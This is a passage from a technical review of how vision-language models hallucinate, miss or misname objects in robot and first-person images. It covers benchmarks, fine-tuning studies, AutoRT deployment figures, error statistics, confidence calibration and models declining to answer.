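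| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

Larger models mostly ignored an absent object that someone had only mentioned. They had more trouble when the task was impossible. Given a scene unrelated to the task, GPT-4o produced goals full of objects that weren't there, although it should have produced no goals. Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes refused, for example by pointing out that the scene contained no phone to pick up.

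Some of the counted errors would do no harm. In one prompt, the researchers told a model to put books on a shelf without bumping into the printer, but the scene had no printer. The model added the goal of not touching the printer, which a robot can easily meet. The renaming test also counts "bucket" as a hallucination when the scene lists a pail. The model has not invented an object in that case, although a robot's software might fail to find the pail under the wrong name.

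Co-occurrence also affected these errors. When the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry task, models tended to add back the washing machine but not the soap. They did this even though the text listed exactly which objects were present, so the error can occur without a poor picture.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a smaller test with simulated pictures, using only the prompts with an added object. The table shows the percentage of added objects that appeared in three VLMs' goals.

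| Model | Picture only | Text only | Picture and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 31.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-11B-Vision | 46.9 | 41.5 | 36.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 33.0 | 24.1 |

Replacing the text with a picture raised the rate by only 1.5 to 5.4 points, so most of the planted objects would have appeared even if the model had read the scene perfectly. However good the camera is, an operator who asks a small model for laundry tasks may get a plan that uses a washing machine that isn't there.

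Feedback helped most when it was specific. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B which objects it had invented, the share of added objects in its goals fell from 60.5% to zero. General advice about hallucination reduced it only to 46.0%. In unrelated scenes, the goals still included 25.4% of the missing objects after specific feedback, down from 66.5%.

A proposal can also be wrong without naming any missing object. One model was told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, and it set the goal of turning on the shower. Another was asked to pick up a cat that wasn't there and chose some clothes instead. Both goals would pass a check that compares object names with the scene list.

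Leaving words out of a request causes other errors. *VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an instruction loses detail that a person wouldn't need, as when "heat up the bread with the microwave" becomes "heat the bread". The researchers changed only the wording, not the simulated rooms, although their name for the resulting failures, "ambient context illusion", suggests that the robot's surroundings mislead it.

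The test used 1,303 pairs of long and short instructions, and three annotators had to agree that the two instructions in each pair meant the same thing. GPT-4o completed 49.1% of the tasks with the long instructions and 39.5% with the short ones. Its share of empty plans, in which it proposed no actions, rose from 10.3% with the long instructions to 18.9% with the short ones.

Qu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on one task, moving two earphones from coloured cubes to the table. It succeeded in five of ten attempts when the instruction mentioned the cubes and in one of ten when it didn't. With so few attempts, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. None of these tests counted how often a model named an absent object, but they do show that models use the words of a request to find the right object. This may also explain why a wrong word can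 lead them to name an object that isn't there.

### First-person video and EgoIllusion

The tests so far used web images, simulated rooms or text. *EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) tests models for hallucination on videos from cameras that people wore while cooking, painting or assembling furniture. It has about 1,400 videos, from 30 seconds to more than five minutes long, and 8,000 questions, half on perception and half on reasoning.

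Annotators wrote the questions to provoke false answers, using three methods:

- *A false premise.* "Where did the person leave their keys?" becomes "Why did the person leave their hat?" in a video with no hat.
- *The wrong object.* The question names something that is in the scene but that the person never handled.
- *The wrong order.* The question rearranges events or pairs an action with the wrong sound.

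Only the first method depends on an object that isn't there. With the second, a model can recognize every object correctly and still be wrong about which one the person used.

Seth and colleagues tested ten models and three people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them.

| | Identifying visual objects | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.4 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.1 | 59.4 |
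| MiniCPM | 69.5 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.3 | 55.8 |
| VideoLlama2 | 41.2 | 47.6 |

Small differences in the averages mean little, since Gemini's six published task scores average 58.5%, not 59.4%. Models did better at identifying objects than the averages suggest, and GPT-4o scored within 15 points of the people.

When Gemini and MiniCPM got yes/no questions wrong, their answer was usually "yes". Seth and colleagues also examined 1,000 wrong answers from the two models and attributed 48.6% of Gemini's and 43.7% of MiniCPM's to perception errors. The rest included mistakes in logic and in following the steps of an activity.

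### Why EgoIllusion doesn't measure the camera's effect

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 87.5% on POPE's popular questions in the tests by Xu and colleagues, and its smaller 3B version scored 56.3% on EgoIllusion's object questions. This 31-point gap cannot be attributed to the first-person camera, because the models differ in size and the benchmarks differ in other ways. EgoIllusion uses long videos instead of photographs, and its annotators wrote the questions to mislead. Some of the questions are open-ended, and another language model judges those answers.

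Misleading questions alone can reduce scores by this much. In the 50-question test by Li, Ling and colleagues, changing the object in the question lowered GPT-5's score on ordinary web photographs by 39 points. HAVEN leads to a similar conclusion for video. The best model on HAVEN scored 61.3%, close to the best score on EgoIllusion, although HAVEN draws on web collections.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 46.9% on the HAVEN video test and 55.8% on EgoIllusion, which uses first-person video. The nine-point gap is more likely due to the tests' different questions than to first-person video reducing hallucination. ENACT kept its questions fixed while changing the camera, but its hallucinations were of state changes that hadn't happened, not of absent objects.

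A limited search found no study that asks POPE-style questions about both robot or first-person images and matched web photographs. The effect of the camera on object hallucination is therefore unknown. The tests with noise and shrinking make it plausible that small, blurred objects in robot images lead to more false answers, but don't show how many more.

Researchers could measure the effect by comparing a person's and a robot's photographs of the same kitchens and workshops. They would record which objects each picture shows, then ask the model about objects absent from both, including some that fit the room and some that don't. If the model wrongly answered yes to 10% of these questions for the person's photographs and 15% for the robot's, about 700 independent questions per set would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Questions about the same room aren't independent, so the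 study would need more questions, spread over many rooms.

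## Whether training on robot and egocentric images closes the gap

If VLMs misread robot images because they were trained on few of them, then training on robot and first-person images should raise their accuracy more on those images than on web photographs. In the 2017 robot tests, training classifiers on the robot's own views closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between robot views and web photographs, which partly supports this explanation.

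Researchers have since trained VLMs on robot and egocentric images, mostly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Many of their tests measure whether a model can tell where things are or what is happening. Few measure whether it can identify the objects, which a proposer also needs to do.

### Questions made from robot recordings

*Robo2VLM* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) turns recordings of robots into multiple-choice questions for training and testing VLMs. The recordings come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection from many laboratories, and show robots that people steered by remote control. Besides camera images, most contain sensor data such as the gripper's position, how far it is open and sometimes the force on it.

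A program uses the sensor data to divide each recording into phases such as approach, contact and release. It picks frames from these phases and fills in question templates. The gripper sensor, for example, supplies the answer to "Is the robot gripper currently open?", so nobody has to label the image. The set has 684,710 questions of eleven kinds, and each question has five answer options.

None of the eleven templates produces a question about which objects are in view. If a question concerns an object, the program takes the object's name from the instruction that came with the recording, so the model never has to name the object itself.

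Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA 1.6 on up to 50,000 of these questions and tested it on others. Accuracy on whether the robot could reach an object rose from 29.3% to 80.2%, and accuracy on whether the robot had completed its task rose from 47.7% to 68.0%. On the 3D direction from the gripper to an object, the fine-tuned model scored 19.4%, which is about chance and no better than before fine-tuning. A person got 60% of those questions right.

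Even the large gain may have little to do with the robot images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model without this training, scored 55.6% on the reach questions, and 90.0% when prompted to reason step by step. Changing the prompt therefore took this newer model further than training on 50,000 robot questions took LLaVA 1.6.

Chen and colleagues also left the model's vision layers unchanged and trained only its language layers. This could help when the vision layers capture an object but the language layers fail to name it, as Chandhok and colleagues found with dog breeds. It can't help the model identify a ball too small for the vision layers to capture. The training and test questions came from the same 463 scenes, so if the split was random, many test images show rooms that also appeared in training.

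Spatial skills can improve with the right training. In *OpenView* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about what lies outside the picture raised its score from 49.5% to 61.6%, slightly above GPT-5's 59.7%. That could help a robot whose wrist camera has a narrow view, but the answers are guesses about things the camera did not record, so an operator would want to keep them out of the list of objects the proposer receives.

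### Training on first-person video

Training the same model on different kinds of video tests the prediction more directly. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exo2Ego* with VideoLLaMA2, a VLM for video. They varied both the pre-training, which mainly teaches the image encoder, and the later fine-tuning on questions. The table gives the average score over a set of tests on first-person video.

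| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person | Third-person | 38.9 |
| Third-person | Both | 41.2 |
| First-person | Both | 48.7 |
| First-person | First-person | 49.1 |

Switching entirely to first-person data added about ten points, most of it from the pre-training. This is good evidence that matching the training images to the test images helps. However, all the tests used first-person video, so the averages don't show how much the gap to third-person video narrowed. Some of the gain may also arise because the first-person pre-training clips and several of the tests, including EgoSchema and QAEgo4D, draw on the same video collection, Ego4D.

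Zhang and colleagues then tried to reuse what models had already learned from third-person video. They used recordings of activities filmed simultaneously by a head camera and four or five outside cameras. They trained one encoder on the outside views, then a second on the head view, together with a network F that estimates the outside-view vectors from the head-view ones. Another network, G, converts these estimates back, and the training penalizes any difference between G(F(x)) and the original vector x. The language model receives both the head-view vectors and the estimated outside-view vectors. This version averaged 55.6.

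The gains over VideoLLaMA2 were much larger in planning and memory than in recognition. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 42.7% on choosing the next step of an activity, and from 48.5% to 62.1% on multiple-choice questions about what had happened earlier in a video. On Charades-Ego, which tests action recognition, the score rose only from 68.1 to 70.9. None of the eight tests measures how many objects a model names.

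Web video already contains a lot of first-person footage, so VLMs may not lack it. For *EgoThinker*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a classifier over 30 million clips from instructional web videos, and it marked 12 million as first-person. They kept the 8.7 million that showed hands handling objects and added clips from existing first-person collections. They generated five million questions and answers from these clips, some about which objects are present and how many. The model they trained scored 54.0% on a navigation test, compared with 42.0% for Qwen2-VL-7B, and 47.1% on planning, versus 38.3%.

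### Teaching first-person cues from third-person video

Reilly, Govind and colleagues (2025), in *From My View to Yours*, worked in the opposite direction, using head-camera video to train a model that watches a kitchen through a fixed camera. They wanted it to pick up details that a head camera shows more clearly, such as what a hand is holding. They had one copy of VideoLLaMA3 answer questions about the head-camera video, then trained a second copy to give the same answers from the fixed-camera video alone, adding a few trainable vectors to help it find the hands.

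They tested the models on 3,881 multiple-choice questions about cooking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions about | Original model, head camera | Original model, outside camera | Trained model, outside camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 81.8 | 66.5 | 73.4 |
| Places that matter to the task | 83.9 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| People handling objects | 78.9 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| Which hand is in use | 67.1 | 64.1 | 65.3 |
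| Average | 77.9 | 71.2 | 74.2 |

The training closed three points of the 6.7-point accuracy gap between the two cameras. GPT-5.1, a general model without this training, scored 72.9% on images from the outside camera.

In this comparison, the same model answered the same questions better from the head camera, which contradicts the simple idea that first-person images are harder to read. However, Reilly and colleagues wrote the questions from the head-camera video, which favours that camera. A cook also looks at the object being handled and holds it close, which gives the head camera an advantage that a robot's camera may lack.

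Reilly and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning made VideoLLaMA3 less accurate, even when the training data included head-camera video. Its average score fell from 71.2% to 65.7% after fine-tuning on third-person video from the same collection, and was 66.0% when head-camera video was added. A team that fine-tunes a VLM on its own robot's recordings could likewise end up with a model that describes them less accurately.

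### Retraining CLIP on more angles

*Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt to improve the image encoder itself. Its training set contained 4.6 million captioned pictures that show about 95,000 objects from many angles. About a quarter of the objects were 3D models, each rendered from 100 directions, and the rest came from videos of real objects. A VLM wrote the captions, but Ruan and colleagues had to tell it what each object was, because it otherwise gave the same object different names from different angles.

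Apart from a small margin, their training minimizes

L + λ Σ d(view, centre)

L is CLIP's usual loss, which pulls a picture's vector towards its caption's vector and away from the vectors of other captions. The centre is a weighted average of the vectors for all views of one object, d is the cosine distance, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The sum covers only the five views of each object farthest from its centre, so training concentrates on the angles the encoder handles worst and leaves most of its output unchanged.

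Three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, gained 8.9 to 10.2 points in average accuracy on four tests with unusual viewpoints. MetaCLIP, trained on more carefully chosen web data, started higher and gained less. The average for its largest version rose from 62.7% to 64.5%, but its score fell slightly on two of the four tests.

The training also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures only 32 pixels wide. The smallest OpenCLIP model fell from 75.8% to 65.0%, and the largest fell from 83.7% to 79.2%. For a robot that sees many small objects, this loss could offset part of the gain on odd angles.

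Ruan and colleagues then put the retrained encoder into LLaVA and had it describe pictures. They counted a description as correct if its meaning was close enough to the object's label, so this test does measure whether a complete VLM names the main object. The table shows the percentage of correct descriptions.

| Pictures | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 7B, retrained encoder | LLaVA 13B | LLaVA 13B, retrained encoder |
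|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, ordinary poses | 67.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Real, unusual poses | 58.7 | 59.1 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| Rendered objects (IM3D) | 58.8 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 63.2 |
| Rendered, difficult angles (ImageNet-V+) | 32.1 | 41.0 | 32.5 | 40.9 |

After retraining, naming accuracy improved by more than eight points on the rendered pictures with difficult angles, but by about one point or less on real photographs of unusual poses, which are closer to what a robot sees. Some of the difference may come from the training set, which includes IM3D renderings made for the same earlier project as ImageNet-V+.

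### Models built for robots

Google's and NVIDIA's VLMs for robots are closely related to general models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it built its July 2026 model on the general Gemini 3.5 Flash and added training data on "embodied reasoning", its term for understanding space, time and physical tasks. The tags on NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 8B* page show that Cosmos Reason 2 uses the architecture of Qwen3-VL. Comparing such a model with a general one of the same age therefore gives a rough idea of what the extra training adds.

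Most of the available figures come from the models' developers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* page reports that the model averaged 62.8 over 15 tests, compared with 60.6 for GPT-5 and 59.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the tests measure pointing and spatial reasoning.

The closest evidence on how well these models read a scene comes from a single picture of tools, and Google chose the picture. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) compares three models that were told to point to the items on a list, which included a wheelbarrow and a drill that weren't in the picture. ER 1.5 missed the scissors, miscounted the hammers and paintbrushes, and pointed to a wheelbarrow. ER 1.6 avoided these mistakes, and Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model, did nearly as well.

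Graesser and Xu also tested how well models read gauges and other instruments. The robot model ER 1.5 succeeded 23% of the time, and Gemini 3.0 Flash, a newer general model, 67%. A newer robot model, ER 1.6, succeeded 86% of the time, or 93% when it could zoom in and run code. An operator who keeps a robot-specialised model for a year may therefore do worse than one who switches to a current general model.

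In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of task progress with 57.4% accuracy, higher than the rival models they tested. A limited search found no independent test of ER 2. Google tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work.

NVIDIA's figures give even less information about how well models name objects from a robot's camera. NVIDIA reports that the first Cosmos Reason averaged 65.7 on robotics and driving tests, and NVIDIA (2026) ranks Cosmos Reason 2 first on the Physical AI Bench leaderboard. NVIDIA also claims that the newer Cosmos 3 leads models of similar size on VANTAGE-Bench, which uses fixed cameras in places such as warehouses.

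ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering) allows a rough comparison between specialised and general models. It has 400 multiple-choice questions on space, movement, object states and multiple views. Google introduced it in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) alongside its first robot VLM, so the company made both the test and one of the models tested. Pei and colleagues measured Qwen2-VL-7B at 37.0% and their own first-person model at 41.8%, a difference of about 19 questions, which could be due to chance. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists GPT-5 at 65.7%. Although these scores come from different set-ups, the gap between Qwen2-VL-7B and the larger GPT-5 is about six times the gain from first-person training.

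Independent tests of general models also show that a model can be good at naming objects without being good at spatial tasks. In the tabletop test by Saccon and colleagues, GPT 5.4 named nearly all the objects but was much less reliable about their distance. Training that improves distance estimates would leave such a model's list of objects almost unchanged. A model's spatial skills can also be uneven. GPT-5 did well on the 3D-position questions in MV-RoboBench but poorly at matching an object between cameras.

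### A new camera or a new home

Fine-tuning covers the cameras and rooms in the training set, but a robot may be used in a home where both are different. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) tests new camera angles on a VLA policy trained in simulation with the camera rotated by up to 20 degrees. The policy succeeded in about 70% of attempts within that range. At 24 degrees its success rate dropped by almost half, to 38.3%, and at 28 degrees it was 32.9%. A policy trained with a standard method did worse, succeeding in 27.9% and 20.6% of attempts at those angles.

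Results are more encouraging for navigation. *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025) describes a program that follows written directions through simulated buildings. The original program reached its goal 36.3% of the time in buildings it had not seen in training when the camera was moved by half a metre and tilted by 30 degrees. Training with camera changes that large raised this to 50.2%, and training with smaller changes, up to 0.4 metres and 20 degrees, raised it to 47.5%.

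The difference probably arises because grasping requires more precision than navigation. A robot that is half a metre off course can still walk past a sofa, but it can't grasp a cup with that much error. Like navigation, naming an object doesn't require an exact position, so a new camera may affect it about as little, though neither experiment measured naming.

General models differ widely in how much a change in viewpoint affects them. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), models compared a picture with a demonstration to judge how far a task had progressed. When the demonstration came from a different viewpoint, GPT-5's score for ranking progress stayed at 89.4, but its estimates of the amount of progress became less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ranking score fell from 83.9 to 50.7.

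A new home also contains new objects. The 2017 classifiers trained on the robot's own views got, on average, fewer than half of the new objects right, even with the same camera they had trained on. A VLM fine-tuned on pictures from one kitchen could have the same weakness in the next, especially if the pictures repeatedly show the same few objects.

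## How far a scene reading can be trusted in deployment

Google DeepMind's AutoRT used VLM scene readings to guide 53 robots, which recorded 77,000 episodes in four office buildings over seven months. One person usually supervised three to five robots, or up to eight if the robots stayed in one place. Ahn and colleagues did not publish a count of wrong descriptions, but they list three perception failures that can spread through the system: hallucinated objects, unfamiliar environments and motion blur.

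### What AutoRT's figures measure

In a sample of 64 scenes, Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 proposed tasks by whether they were safe and feasible. They judged 228 of them, or 88%, acceptable. The filter rejected 45 tasks, of which 17 were unacceptable and 28 were acceptable. Of the 214 tasks that remained, 200, or 93%, were acceptable. The other 14 all came from episodes meant for human operators, where the prompt asked for varied tasks, and the operators refused them.

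These figures count tasks that were unsuitable for any reason, including any that needed two arms but whose objects the VLM named correctly. If the labellers rejected every task whose object was missing, at most 31 of the 259 tasks (12%) involved a hallucinated object. The figures give no upper bound on the number of objects the VLM missed, because an object it doesn't name produces no task to label. The filter caught 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks (55%), but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 71%.

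Ahn and colleagues also compared two VLMs as describers, PaLI and FlexCap, on 70 scenes. They scored them by how varied the resulting tasks were, not by whether the descriptions were right. FlexCap scored slightly higher, but a describer that reports unusual objects that aren't in the scene could also score well.

A separate safety test used five scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without the robot constitution or a filter, 9 of 50 proposed tasks were safe. With the constitution in both the proposer's and the filter's prompts, 25 of the 30 tasks that passed the filter were safe. The other five may have been unsafe because the VLM missed a hazard or because the language model ignored a rule, and the results don't show which.

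### How errors in a list add up

AutoRT's describer names five objects per scene. If each name independently has probability p of being right, all n names in a list are right with probability pⁿ. The table gives pⁿ as a percentage.

| Accuracy per name | 5 names | 10 names | 20 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| 95 | 77 | 60 | 36 |
| 90 | 59 | 35 | 12 |
| 80 | 33 | 11 | 1 |

How much errors in the list of objects matter depends on what the robot does with the list. A task such as "pick sponge" relies on one name, so at 95% accuracy the robot has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong target, however long the list is. At that rate, it would choose the wrong target in about 3,850 of 77,000 such episodes. A rule against working near blades relies on the whole scene, because missing a single knife is enough to break it.

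Errors within one picture are unlikely to be independent, since dim light or blur affects several objects at once. Correlation doesn't change the average number of errors. Five names at 95% accuracy give an average of 0.25 wrong names per list in any case. It does change how those errors are spread:

- If errors always occurred together, 95% of lists would be perfect and 5% would be wrong throughout.
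- If two errors never occurred in the same list, 75% of lists would be perfect and 25% would have one wrong name.

The 77% for independent errors is close to the bottom of this range. At 90% accuracy per name, the range is 50% to 90%, and independent errors give 59%. When errors cluster, more lists are therefore fully correct than the table suggests, but the lists with errors contain many more of them. Clustered errors may also be easier to catch, because one check for darkness or blur could flag all the errors in a picture.

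### Errors that repeat

An operator might hope to remove errors by asking the model several times. This works poorly when the model makes the same mistake each time. In the tests in *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), 76% to 99% of the misses on object-detection pictures recurred in every repeated call. The correlation ρ between repeated calls was 0.60 to 0.98 for whether a model reported a real object. The standard formula for the number of independent trials that m correlated ones are worth is

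m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With these values, ten calls on the same picture give only as much information as 1.0 to 1.6 independent calls. Asking a model to edit its own draft didn't help with reading screens either, because the model confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate. Self-review did help two of three models with counting from photographs.

Checking an answer with a different model catches more errors than asking the same model again. In a test of clicking on items, where disagreement between two answers counted as an alarm, a second call to GPT-6.1 caught 4 of its 23 errors, while a call to another model caught 14. Using a close-up for the second call also helped, catching 40% to 50% of the remaining errors with the same model and 68% to 78% with the other one.

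Different models often make the same errors. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 VLMs from eight architecture families. Their errors overlapped so much that the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong although the best model was right. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially if both come from the same family. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 questions on which three separately trained models all gave wrong answers with high confidence while making little use of the image. These cases show that such agreement happens, but they are too few to show that it is common.

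In a fleet, one error can also affect several robots. AutoRT builds its map of detected objects once for each environment and copies it to every robot there. If the map wrongly places a sponge on a shelf, any robot looking for a sponge may drive there.

### What a benchmark score covers

A benchmark score is evidence only about the model version, prompt, and kinds of camera and object that were tested. An operator who changes any of these needs new evidence.

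How accurately a model judges whether a robot has completed a task depends heavily on where the images come from. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on whether 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources had succeeded. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o averaged 69%, compared with 89% in an earlier test by other researchers that used recordings from a single robot dataset.

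The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77% accuracy in judging outcomes, but accuracy varied widely by task. Models were almost always right when the outcome depended on whether an object had visibly moved. No model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where the outcome depends on whether parts made contact. An operator relying on the 77% average would trust the model too much on inserting pegs and too little on moving cups. The models also tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous, so a robot could record failed practice attempts as successful.

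A model's name and rank also don't reliably predict how well it will do on a new task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models could tell real faces from generated ones. Claude Opus 4.8, a flagship model, scored 64.0%, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.7%. Answers also varied with the prompt. The researchers ran the test six times with different example pictures in the prompt, and about a quarter of the answers changed at least once. Some of this variation was random, because repeating an identical prompt changed 1.5% to 11.6% of the answers in the four models they checked.

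Average accuracy doesn't show much about how well a model detects rare objects, because common ones make up most of the total. Suppose one in every 500 objects on a robot's tables is a knife. A model that misses every knife but nothing else has a recall of 99.8%, the same as a model that misses one object in 500 at random and finds almost all the knives. Erol makes a similar argument about compressed models, that two with similar accuracy can carry different risks if one consistently misses rare objects and the other invents plausible details.

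### Testing on the robot's own pictures

An operator can measure a model's error rate under deployment conditions by testing it on photographs taken with the robot's own camera, in its usual positions and light. Someone has to write down what is in each scene before the model reads it. The test should use the same prompt and model version that the robot will use, and the operator should count misses, misidentifications and hallucinations separately.

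Suppose the operator wants to know how often the model misses a knife. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that still fits a perfect result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 scenes without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, or one knife in 33. To show that the rate is below 1%, the operator needs 299 scenes without a miss. The table shows how many independent scenes the operator needs for each limit and number of misses.

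| Misses in the test | Rate below 10% | Rate below 5% | Rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The operator has to fix the number of scenes in advance, because adding scenes until the result looks good makes the limit on the error rate too optimistic. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that researchers typically compare robot policies on 20 to 30 real trials, which is too few to tell the policies apart reliably. A scene reader that makes no errors in 30 scenes could still be wrong almost 10% of the time.

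The scenes also have to differ. Three hundred consecutive video frames of one table provide little more information than one trial, because the same knife stays hidden or visible throughout. If an operator photographs 30 scenes ten times each, and the correlation between pictures of one scene is 0.5, the 300 pictures provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. Even if the model made no mistakes, the operator could conclude only that the miss rate is below about 5.5%.

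Random pictures contain too few rare objects to test a model on them. If one table in 100 has a knife on it, a sample of 300 random tables will include about three with knives, so the operator has to place knives where people would leave them. If a robot must avoid ten kinds of hazardous object, each kind has to appear 299 times, although one picture can include several kinds. Testing for hallucinations requires scenes where an expected object is missing, such as a sink without a sponge.

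If the model makes errors in long lists, the operator can check whether the length of the list causes them. *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which a model names five marked objects at once and, for comparison, one at a time. If the model does better with one object at a time, changing the request may help more than changing the camera.

### Confidence on poor pictures

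A local test gives an average error rate, but an operator would also like a warning when a particular reading is likely to be wrong. Two possible signals are stated confidence and token probability. Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Token probability is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, which an operator can read directly from open models.

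*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares the two signals in two small models. The models identified the dish in each of 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous then damaged the photographs in six ways, including compression, motion blur and low light. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 99% on the clean photographs and 93% with the strongest motion blur, but only 22% in the strongest low light, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition.

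Ferdous scored each confidence signal by the chance that it was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the signal is useless, and 1 means it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. Stated confidence usually scored about 0.5. Token probability scored above 0.9 in most conditions but fell to 0.62 in the darkest pictures, where a warning would be most useful. These scores are rough because each condition had only 100 pictures and most had few errors.

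Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, found a similar failure with artificial fog. They used 1,000 MSCOCO photographs with outdoor objects, drew a red box around one object in each, and asked five small models to identify it from four options. They set the fog level by visibility, the distance at which a black object almost disappears. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-2B on the first 300 photographs, in percent. For the last column, they prompted the model to give a low number if the image was too unclear.

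| Visibility | Correct answers | Stated confidence | Stated confidence with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99 | 95 | 98 |
| 62.5 m | 98 | 95 | 96 |
| 15.6 m | 74 | 93 | 93 |
| 7.8 m | 36 | 89 | 92 |
| 1.95 m | 22 | 90 | 96 |

The model's confidence stayed at about 90% when it was only guessing, even with an instruction that should have lowered it. Token probability helped show whether an answer was correct in light fog, but not in thick fog. In the murkier fog and underwater images, three of the models were right only 45% to 50% of the time when they gave their answer a probability of at least 90%.

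Fog is rare indoors, and both studies tested small models on images degraded by software. But low light is common there, and Ferdous recommends checking the image before giving it to the model. A robot can measure brightness and sharpness with ordinary software and, if either is too low, turn on a light or take another picture.

A probability threshold that works on one task may also fail on another. In Erol's tests, the compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B was overconfident on questions about images, while the smaller SmolVLM2 was underconfident on captions. An operator who kept only outputs with a probability above 90% would accept many of Qwen's wrong answers and discard many of SmolVLM2's acceptable captions.

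Larger models have improved, at least on some tasks. In the portrait test by Kim and colleagues, most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newer models tested in July, had an average stated confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Its confidence was 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, a useful but small difference.

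The good match between confidence and accuracy did not carry over to a different task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering without images and found that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, while its answers were right about 82% of the time. An operator therefore has to check both accuracy and how well confidence matches it on the robot's own images.

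Training a model to state its confidence more accurately may not solve the problem. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the text Qwen3-VL-8B writes before it states its confidence. The model's confidence in what it saw hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% after training meant to improve calibration. The trained model's confidence was therefore, if anything, less connected to its account of the picture.

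### Models that decline to answer

A robot could also let the model decline to name an object. Fauzan and Surya tested this by adding an option to their questions. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B chose the option 85% of the time when it was worded "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" and 53% of the time when it was worded "I don't know". The wording mattered less for the other models, but SmolVLM2 chose the longer option for 96% of the questions about clear pictures, so that answer is useless as a warning from SmolVLM2.

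The option to decline failed on yes/no questions. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a bicycle, the four models that had used the option sensibly almost never declined in thick fog. They answered "no" nearly every time, with high confidence. If a robot checks its list of objects with yes/no questions, a very poor picture may therefore cause more misses than hallucinations, because the check would remove real objects, such as a knife, along with false ones.

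Tests on first-person video are closer to a robot's situation. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,636 questions that a viewer could not answer from the accompanying video of an indoor space. Some rest on a false premise, such as what the teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is no teddy bear. Others ask for information that the video lacks, such as who put a vase on a table. The table gives the percentage of these questions that models and people declined to answer.

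| | False premise | Missing information | All five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.2 | 51.9 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.4 | 72.0 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.7 | 86.3 | 42.8 |
| People | 94.2 | 99.1 | 91.2 |

The false-premise questions resemble a robot's request about an object that isn't there. Even the best model accepted the premise about 60% of the time. Larger models, different prompts and longer reasoning helped only slightly. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

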